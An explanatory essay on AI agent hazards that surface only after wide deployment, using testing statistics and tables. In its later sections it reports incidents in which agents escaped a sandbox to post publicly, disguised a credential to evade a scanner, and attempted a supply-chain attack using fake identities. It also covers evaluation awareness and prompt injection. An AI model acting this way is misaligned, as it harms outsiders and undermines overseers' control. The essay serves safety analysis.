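# AI agent risks that appear only after large-scale and cross-border deployment

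## What it means for a hazard to appear only after release

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an email account. Companies use agents to write software, run parts of a business and handle personal errands, and they test an agent before letting outside customers use it. But some hazards are discovered, or first arise, only when people run the agent millions of times, with real accounts and real money, in countries whose languages and services the testers never tried. Anyone judging an agent by its test results therefore needs to know how much of its real use those results cover.

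### From answering to acting

A chatbot answers a question with text, and a person then decides what to do with it. An agent is given a goal and chooses and carries out the steps itself, such as searching a mailbox, comparing offers and placing an order. In Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, from August 2026, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says the agent keeps working while the user has a shower or goes to sleep. An agent may therefore have already sent a mistake in an email, while a chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until someone acts on it.

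Before release, developers run capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do and whether it could give real help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. They also have people attack the agent, which is called red teaming. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) lists the failures that testers try to provoke: invented facts, misuse of tools, leaks of sensitive data, and actions outside the approved scope. Prompt injection gets special attention. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

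Agents are hard to test because they can reach a correct result through unacceptable steps. An agent may book the right meeting after opening a personnel file that it should not have read. Huo and Pan (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, the recorded sequence of an agent's steps, tool calls and results. Testers often have no agreed correct trajectory to compare it with, and the agent may take different steps the next time it runs the same task. They also lack an accepted measure of how much of an agent's possible behaviour a set of tests has covered, so they have no standard way to tell whether 3,000 passed tests have shown most of what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, calls the result an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release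 does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

### Model, system and deployment

Part of the gap comes from using the word "AI" for three different things. The model is the trained network. The system is that network with its instructions, tools and permissions. A deployment is the system in use by particular people in a particular setting.

A system needs to be distinguished from its deployment because a hazard can appear when an unchanged system moves to a new setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending-machine shop in its own offices. In the first round, the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them, and lost money. Anthropic then used improved models, added oversight tools and put a second agent in charge as "CEO", and results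 in the office got much better. When the same system went to the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish for the machine. A certificate based on the second round of office results would have been accurate but of little use to the newspaper. However, all three runs were trials involving trivial sums, two at Anthropic and one at the newspaper, and one case cannot show what it was about the newspaper that mattered.

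The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), released on 1 July, concludes that evaluations must cover the deployed system, including its model, tools, environment and users, rather than the model alone. It adds that existing evaluations systematically mismeasure the risk of agents, and that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products. The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, consists of 40 scientists and experts from every region who serve in a personal capacity (United Nations, 2026). Its members broadly agree on the report but do not necessarily endorse every sentence, and the report does not state the position of the UN or its member states.

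Nobody can satisfy the rule literally before release. A company that sells one model to ten thousand firms cannot test ten thousand systems, let alone test them with users who have not signed up yet. The rule makes better sense as a limit on what a test result can support. A test of the model supports a claim about the model, but a claim about a deployment needs evidence from that deployment or something close to it. Some of that evidence can come only from use, and the panel asks for continuous measurement after release, with real users and tasks. The European Union's AI Act does not easily fit this approach. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and AI systems, and tacitly assumes that both have clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards.

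### Hazard, incident and near miss

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), distinguish AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm has happened. An AI incident is an event or circumstance, or a series of events, in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from a malfunction in one or more AI systems or from the way people developed or used them. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the event or circumstance *could plausibly* lead to such harm. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, therefore counts as a hazard.

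A late-appearing hazard is a source of possible harm that tests before release did not show and that use reveals or creates. The definition of a hazard covers the system's design, training and operating context as well as the model, so a hazard can lie in a permission that someone set too wide. The definition of an incident does not require a release. In July 2026, as Anadolu reported, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a cybersecurity test. That incident happened at the testing stage and the test revealed the hazard, so it was not late-appearing.

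### Four reasons why a hazard appears late

Suppose a company builds an office agent that reads and sends email, keeps calendars and opens shared files. In 3,000 test sessions, the company sees no serious unauthorised actions, such as sending a confidential file to an outsider or wiping a mailbox without instruction. It then releases the agent in many countries, and customers start 1 million sessions a day. The agent's exposure is the number of sessions in which a failure could occur. Customer use creates as much exposure as the entire test about every four minutes.

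A hazard can fail to appear in those 3,000 sessions because it is too rare, because it needs conditions they lacked, because it arises from many agents or users together, or because something changes after release.

Some hazards are too rare to show up reliably in testing. If one session in 100,000 ends in a leaked file, a test of 3,000 sessions has about a 97% chance of showing no leak, while a million customer sessions a day would produce about ten. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes the same pattern in language models, which may give safe answers throughout a small trial but reveal dangerous information once they handle billions of requests. Access from many countries increases exposure and can also hide an uneven distribution of failures. If all ten daily leaks occurred in one language that accounts for 1% of sessions, its speakers would face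 a rate of one in 1,000. The test would include only about 30 sessions in that language, so it would very probably still miss the problem.

More test sessions do not help if none of them includes the condition that triggers the failure. The company may have tested its agent on tidy English mailboxes with patient colleagues as users, while customers will bring contradictory orders from two managers and websites with weak security. Something like the second case reportedly happened in ordinary use in Australia this year. According to Anadolu, a man asked an agent for a place in a heavily booked Pilates class, and the agent got into the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* covers guidance in which the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK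 and the US warn that complex models that interact with real-world systems can behave in ways their creators did not foresee, which makes it difficult to assess security risks fully before deployment.

Pre-release tests cannot easily show how a model behaves when it is not being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, an ability known as evaluation awareness, so a clean result may describe only how the model behaves during tests. Release in many countries also adds conditions that the tests lacked. The United Nations panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards may also miss local forms of abuse, such as the panel's example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language.

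A hazard can also arise from interactions between agents that each passed their own tests. Two office agents in different firms might keep moving the same meeting, each in response to the other's last change. Or one customer might put a sentence into a shared document that another customer's agent later treats as an instruction. The United Nations panel names miscoordination, conflict and collusion among the risks of interacting agents, and says that tests of single agents cannot detect the risks that emerge from many. *Before It's Too Late*, an essay by Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, attributes part of the difficulty to the models inside current agents, which do not always return the same output for the same input.

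*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which appears on the website of Australia's industry department, says that such risks "rarely happen without warning" and arise from identifiable conditions of the deployment. But the passage concerns agents under a single organisation's authority, and that organisation can examine all of them. When an office agent in Brazil negotiates with a supplier's agent in Poland, each firm and each country's regulator may see only one half of the exchange.

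A hazard that arises from changes after release may not exist when the system is tested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points to deployments that evaluators assess under restricted access and that later gain more powerful tools, different users or another institutional setting. Six months after release, a customer may connect an office agent to a payment system, or thieves may learn which wording it accepts as legitimate. The range of tools available to agents also keeps growing. National borders make such changes harder to track. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a system shared by a developer, a foreign evaluator, a cloud provider and a downstream user, so a failure that one of them discovers may matter to the others. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can neither monitor how people abroad use it nor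 withdraw it.

### What the word "only" claims

A hazard appears *only* after release if no test could have found it earlier. Often, though, a hazard stays hidden until release because nobody looked for it. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. The United Nations panel reports that machine translation in that language has rendered smallpox as syphilis, and "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" as a sentence about intravenous insecticides. These errors come from translation software, not agents, and the panel names no patient harmed by them, so in the OECD's terms they are a hazard. A nurse who reads both languages could have found them before release with a page of sample sentences.

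A failure can surprise everyone and still be one that testing could have found. Nageswaran's newspaper column *AI does not know what it doesn’t know* describes *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had real email accounts, lasting memory and authority to act for their owners. They documented 11 successes. Agents disclosed private medical records and wiped email servers, and a fake governance document gave one attacker hidden control over several sessions. Nageswaran stresses that nobody had predicted these failures and concludes that better regulation cannot address unknowns of this kind. The study seems to support a narrower conclusion, because 20 people found the failures in two weeks, in an exercise that a large developer could run before release.

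For a hazard that no feasible test could have shown, let the office agent leak a file once in 100 million sessions. Customers will see a leak about every 100 days, and the company would have to run 100 million test sessions to expect a single one. (A real case is hard to name with confidence, because once people know of a failure, anyone can write the test that would have caught it.)

Developers can also forecast some failures that their tests have not yet produced. Jones and colleagues looked at the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, and found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably as the number of queries rises. Forecasts based on this pattern could predict such behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test. If a whole agent session behaved like a single query, which is a generous assumption, 3,000 test sessions would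 support a forecast for 3 million. That might well catch the leak that happens once in 100,000 sessions. But 3 million sessions is only three days of use, and the leak that happens once in 100 million would stay out of range. The forecast is also based on the test queries, so it has the same gaps as that sample.

What counts as feasible depends on the kind of test as well as its size. The United Nations panel reports that in 2026 an AI model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program used worldwide. Automated tools had run the affected code 5 million times without detecting the flaw.

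## How much a clean test result proves

Even 5 million clean runs only rule out failure rates above a certain limit, which depends on the number of runs. A few lines of algebra give the limit for the office agent's 3,000 clean sessions.

### The bound for zero failures

Suppose that every session fails with the same probability *p*, and that no session's outcome affects another's. One session passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* sessions all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high, a clean run would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at one chance in twenty and reject any *p* that would make a clean run less likely than that. The highest *p* they cannot reject solves

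(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the rate of serious failures is 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. With a million customer sessions a day, the company therefore cannot rule out 1,000 serious failures a day. To claim at most one a day, it would need a bound of 1 in a million, which takes about 3 million clean tests. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

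The bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate. An agent that fails once in a billion sessions would almost certainly pass all 3,000 tests, just like one that never fails. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes tests of a small model on a security-related coding task, before and after extra training meant to make its code safer. Two thousand runs of either version typically produced no failures, so they could not show whether the training had helped. Telling the two failure rates apart took a few hundred thousand runs.

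Developers and researchers publish clean results from tests before release. Reichherzer and colleagues cite an anti-scheming study in which one OpenAI model never misgraded in 2,800 runs, which is still consistent with a true rate of about 1 in 930. They also cite the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model tried to get around an automatic review in 0.0% of samples. How reassuring that is depends on the number of samples, since zero cases in 300 is consistent with a rate of 1 in 100, and zero in 300,000 with a rate of 1 in 100,000.

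### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers met this limit long before there were AI agents. One requirement for civil aircraft allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) concludes that someone with no prior opinion about a program, after watching it run for some time without failure, should give it an even chance of running for as long again. On the same assumption, the office agent's 3,000 clean tests give it an even chance of getting through its next 3,000 sessions without failure, which is about four minutes of customer use. Its chance of getting through the first day's one million sessions without failure is 3,000 in 1,003,000, or 0.3%.

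A company may have good reasons, such as a long record with similar products, to expect more reliability than a clean test alone can show. Most of its confidence then comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude that a system's median time to failure is a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand, must essentially believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

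Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that may fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour missions. Seeing one failure would take over a million years of testing on average with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Agents avoid part of this problem because a company can run thousands of sessions in parallel. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers can confirm very low failure rates for a slow system if they can run it much faster in tests than in service. However, someone must also judge whether each result was correct, which often takes longer than the run. At one minute per trajectory, a person would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to review 3 million trajectories. An automatic judge is faster, but if it misses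 half the leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate doubles.

Fixing each failure as it turns up brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults appear first and the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If a company finds a leak in session 2,900, retrains the agent and finds no leaks in the last 100 sessions, it has 100 clean tests of the new version and some indirect evidence from the old one.

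*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, developers would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so the zero-failure test would take only a few million miles for them.

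Young (2020) gives much lower figures in *Automated Driving System Safety*, calculating from data for California, the United States and China that a few million miles are typically enough to validate a "Vision Zero" criterion for fatal crashes. After a few million clean miles, 3/*n* is still far above the American death rate, so the disagreement seems to come from the criterion rather than the arithmetic. Young's method would still require 1.9 billion miles in Sweden, because human drivers there already have so few fatal crashes.

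### When 3,000 sessions are not 3,000 tests

The formula assumes that test sessions are independent and have the same failure rate as sessions in real use. Sessions may not be independent if their tasks resemble one another. Suppose the company wrote 100 office tasks and ran each 30 times. If failures depended only on chance within each run, it would have 3,000 independent tests. If they depended only on the task, so that each task either always failed or never did, the repeats would add nothing. The company would effectively have 100 tests, and a clean result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. Most agents probably fall between these two cases.

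Failures tend to cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested three small models on large numbers of template-generated arithmetic word problems and found that a small set of inputs caused failures at disproportionately high rates. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises the related concern that software for predicting an agent's failures may score well by recognising hard tasks, without detecting that a particular run has gone wrong.

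Repeated runs are still useful because some tasks fail only occasionally. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tries to predict, from an initial five answers per prompt, which prompts will fail only under deeper sampling. A prompt with a 1% failure rate will pass all five runs about 95% of the time. A tester with a fixed budget must therefore choose between more tasks and more runs of each, and clustering is a reason to put new tasks first.

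The second half of the assumption fails when customers bring a different mix of tasks. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that testers can predict performance in use only if their test cases are statistically representative of that environment. Suppose the office agent leaks files only when an email comes from outside the firm, and such emails appear in 2% of the test sessions but 20% of customers' sessions. The company then has only 60 relevant tests, so it can't rule out a leak in about one such session in 20. With 200,000 of these sessions a day, that means up to 10,000 leaks, ten times what the simple bound allowed. The same calculation for a language with 30 test sessions gives a bound of about one in ten.

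A trial release can bring the mix of tested sessions closer to real use, but the same formula still applies. The formula gives only an average failure rate, so it doesn't show whether a single cause may make many sessions fail at once.

### Forecasting from near failures

Counting only passes and failures loses information, because a query that produced a refusal might have had a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer, or a one-in-fifty chance. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on that chance, which they call the query's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful answer, they compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word or part of a word. For a general kind of behaviour, they sample 100 or 500 answers to the same query and count how many show that behaviour.

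The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Rank the test queries by elicitation probability and keep the ten highest. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top one stands for roughly the worst query in 1,000, and the tenth for the worst in 100.
2. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, and fit a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a line for many kinds of data.
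4. Extend the line to the planned number of queries and convert the score back to a probability.

If the worst query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance, the line predicts about 5% for the worst in 10,000, 13% for the worst in 100,000 and 26% for the worst in a million. The harmful answer would probably not appear in a 1,000-query test with one answer per query.

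Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries per substance. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst case. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% did. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they give a developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average query.

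Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to an agent's. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for a model acting as an assistant in sales, medicine and other fields, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which gained power, avoided shutdown or copied the model elsewhere. Their forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by five percentage points on average. But these were multiple-choice questions, and the researchers accept that a model may behave differently on an open-ended task.

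*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states the method's two assumptions. The scores must keep to a straight line far beyond the tested range, and the test must include the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures in use. Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and scored each by the chance that the model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

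The second assumption seems harder to defend. If testers can learn little about a model's behaviour on a rare kind of input from its behaviour on common ones, no statistical method that uses only the common inputs can predict the rare failures. In one test, a set of 44 attempts to extract a password from a model usually contained none of the specially optimised attacks, which made up 0.32% of the total. A set of 891 attempts usually contained at least one, and these attacks were far more dangerous than the line predicted.

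### Applying this to agents

Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the forecast outside language models, which they believe nobody had done before. Their agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal and must avoid visible traps. They score each grid by how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. Only 0.15% of grids contain traps, so a test of 96 grids usually includes none, while a simulated deployment of 1,920 includes about three.

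Their remedy is to change the agent. They repeatedly split the training tasks into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and train the agent so that the forecast from the test fits the deployment. In the grid world, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and also reduced the worst failures. Ordinary training for higher reward improved the forecast there by about as much. The special method's advantage was clearer in the password test, where it cut the error by a factor of about 60. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model may lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

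The grid with traps has an exact score for every task, but a company testing an office agent would have to define how close a session came to leaking a file. It could instead run each session many times and count the leaks, but 100 repeats of 3,000 sessions would take 300,000 runs, each with its own copy of the mailbox and calendar. That is a tenth of the 3 million clean tests, and it would produce a forecast that depends on all the assumptions above.

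Other work from 2026 estimates the rate of a failure that the developer has already named. The usual method is to modify a model so that it fails often, count its failures, and calculate the original model's rate from them. Reichherzer and colleagues modify the model by reversing the change that safety training made to its word probabilities, then going further in the same direction until failures become common. With about 1,000 checked runs and many unchecked ones, they estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of direct measurements. They worked on narrow coding tasks and needed full access to the model from before and after safety training, which outside testers of a closed model rarely have.

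*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which considers agents, warns that the estimate can become highly unstable if the modified model rarely fails in one of the ways that matter for the original, even when the tester sees many failures. This could easily happen with an agent that could leak a file through email, a shared folder or a calendar invitation.

Red teaming cannot fill the gap because finding one failure is different from estimating its probability, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. If an attacker gets a file out of the agent after two weeks of trying, the company learns that a leak is possible, but not whether to expect one a day or one a decade.

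### Ranking failures by severity and frequency

A strong objection to counting failures is that a single catastrophe matters more than thousands of wrongly booked meetings. Engineers set the permitted failure rate for aircraft so low because a crash does so much harm. By contrast, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a moderately dependable surgical robot could often reduce risk, since human surgeons also fail quite often.

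But severity cannot replace frequency, because people still have to decide how often they will accept a severe failure. Even a rate of one failure in a billion hours gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that is for just one of the many critical systems on board. Small harms also add up when an agent runs a million sessions a day.

A practical way to use both is to set a maximum acceptable frequency for each failure based on its harm, then compare it with the highest frequency the test results don't rule out. The acceptable frequencies below are invented for the office agent, and a real company would have to justify its own.

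| Failure | Seen in 3,000 tests | Tests leave room for | Acceptable | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting booked at the wrong time | 6 | 4,000 a day | 10,000 a day | No more |
| Mailbox wiped, with a backup | 0 | 1,000 a day | 10 a day | 300,000 |
| Confidential file sent to an outsider | 0 | 1,000 a day | 1 a day | 3 million |
| A customer's whole archive made public | 0 | 1,000 a day | 1 in 10 years | 11 billion |

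Dividing the third column by the fourth gives the ranking. The wrongly booked meetings come last, although they are the only failure anyone saw. The other three failures have the same bound, so their order depends only on severity. In that sense the reply is correct about clean results, because frequency can't yet be used to rank failures that testers haven't seen.

The ranking also shows where more testing is worthwhile. The company could probably run 300,000 tests for wiped mailboxes, and might manage 3 million for leaked files. Supporting the claim about archives would take 11 billion sessions, or 30 years even at the rate of customer use, so no test before release can do it. The company would do better to limit the damage from that failure. If the agent's permissions let it share at most one file per session, the worst a single session can do is leak one file, which is the failure in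 the row above.

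## Comparing the test with the conditions of real use

A limit of one shared file per session in testing protects customers only if the agent they use has the same limit. Every test result likewise depends on the test conditions. Before release, a company can list those conditions and the conditions of real use, then compare the two lists to see how closely they match.

### Listing the differences

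The first list describes the agent's tools, its permissions, the data it could read, the length of its tasks, the people it dealt with and its internet access during the test. The second describes the same six conditions in real use, based on what the product allows rather than what the company expects customers to do. If a condition differs between the lists, the company treats it as untested, however many sessions the agent has passed. For the office agent, the comparison might look like this (the entries are invented).

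| Condition | In the 3,000 tests | In real use | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Email, calendar, shared files | The same, plus a payment system | Any action with money |
| Permissions | A junior employee's account | Sometimes a director's account | Handling of salary and personnel files |
| Data | 200 tidy messages | Ten years of mail | Choosing between old and new orders |
| Task length | Up to 15 minutes | Standing tasks that run for weeks | Whatever goes wrong after 15 minutes |
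| People | Colleagues and a few friendly outsiders | Strangers, rivals and thieves | Requests made in bad faith |
| Internet access | Saved copies of 50 websites | The open web | Pages written to mislead agents |

The zero-failure formula gives no bound on the failure rate under a condition that wasn't tested. An agent that passes three thousand sessions without a payment system could still get every payment wrong. The company can add sessions with a payment system, or withhold the payment system from customers until it has done so.

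Combinations of conditions are harder to test than single conditions, since six conditions with two settings each make 64 combinations. But testing each condition separately can miss failures. An agent that handles strangers' emails safely and makes payments safely may still pay a stranger's fake invoice. It makes sense to start with the combinations that could do the most harm.

A failure in a test is stronger evidence than a pass. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that completing a task proves an AI system can do at least that much, but that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another.

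Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury explain that testing a whole task from request to result requires something close to the deployed system, with realistic requests and a way to check side effects such as changed files. They also cite a survey of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests concerned matters such as security, performance and resilience. The second list should therefore include tools that time out and services that don't respond, because customers will encounter both.

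The comparison should also cover instructions and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of models in realistic email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions meant to provoke mistakes. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol had an unauthorised transaction rate of 38.0%, which fell to 7.4% when OpenAI added a policy telling the model when to ask for the user's approval. Users get this policy by default, but a firm that replaced it with its own instructions could no longer rely on the lower figure.

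### OpenAI's long-running model

Task length was the main difference between testing and real use in a case that OpenAI disclosed on 20 July 2026. The model involved could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company and then saw failures that its existing evaluations had not captured.

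OpenAI ran the model in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts what an agent can reach. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one internal evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in the sandbox and posted its results on GitHub.

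OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the new training method. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. The method was harmless, but a confidential file would have been just as hard to take back. A test that ended after half an hour would have missed the breach.

In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. An automatic scanner blocked the attempt because it used a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concludes that a series of steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve, even if each step looks acceptable alone. A test that judges one action at a time doesn't cover this risk.

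OpenAI paused access and turned the observed failures into new adversarial evaluations. It had found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session, and it gave users a clearer view of what the agent had done.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on the machine. It failed only because it timed out, so the low severity rating seems to depend partly on luck. OpenAI has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed, but it doesn't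 give the number of sessions, and without that nobody can calculate a bound on the failure rate.

### The 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, encountered a related problem while testing agents' hacking skills. It ran the agents in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran seven models, 122 times in all, to compare a new range with an existing one.

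AISI deliberately gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and actions. OpenAI says the task instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

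From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

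| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. A 95% interval for the underlying rate contains every *p* that would make a result this far from *p* unsurprising. With *n* runs, the observed share typically misses *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and statisticians allow 1.96 times that distance. The ends of the interval therefore solve

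|0.082 − *p*| = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/122),

which gives 4.5% and 14.4%.

AISI points out that nobody can buy these models in the configurations it tested, so its results don't give a failure rate for products on sale. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. The office agent would normally have its safeguards on and a task it could solve.

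The figure also combines models with very different failure rates, so it depends on how the 122 runs were divided among them. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but their 44 runs combined are too few to rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 15.

The range of 4.5% to 14.4% is probably too narrow even for this setup, because the calculation treats the runs as independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort.

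### When a realistic test harms outsiders

AISI's agents used an internet connection that AISI had given them to make the test realistic. They did not break out of their sandbox, but people who had never agreed to take part had to deal with the results. The Hugging Face breach also began in a test.

Any company that follows the two lists will face a tradeoff between making the test safe and making it realistic. If an office agent can email only the company's own addresses during the test, it has no chance to deceive or harm a stranger, so the test can't show whether it would. If it can email anyone, it could deceive or harm real strangers during the test. As agents become more capable, companies need realistic tests more, but those tests can also do more damage.

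AISI acknowledges that it accepted open internet access when models were weaker and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect, so the case was probably closer to a near miss than an incident. But it also reports that several instances came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on someone's vigilance. The maintainer refused the code, for example, and a member of the public opened a suspicious file inside an isolated environment built for the purpose.

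AISI is now building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, and its testers must justify internet access each time. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks to confirm that a task can be solved by the intended route. These changes should help, but restricting the agent to a list of permitted websites also makes the test less like the open web. The company should still include that difference in its list of ways the test differs from real use.

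### Repeating the incident in simulation

A simulation avoids the danger to strangers. After the July incident, AISI built one to see whether other models would also carry out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. The agent faced a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. There was no real network, so other language models wrote the replies the agent received from its tools.

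AISI ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. It had based the test on a hazard discovered by accident in another company's model. The system card included results from the test on 3 September, about five weeks after the incident. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was in bounds. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500. The rate depends on the instructions as well as on the model.

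One clearer statement of scope in the instruction reduced the attacks by a factor of 30, and a company could add such a statement to its product at almost no cost. There were still 2 attacks in 500 runs, however, and the 95% confidence interval for the attack rate extends up to 1.4%.

Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its notes show that in some of those cases it had recognised the messages as automated. Testers who always answer the agent's questions therefore do not test whether the human approval step works when a customer leaves the agent with only an automatic reply.

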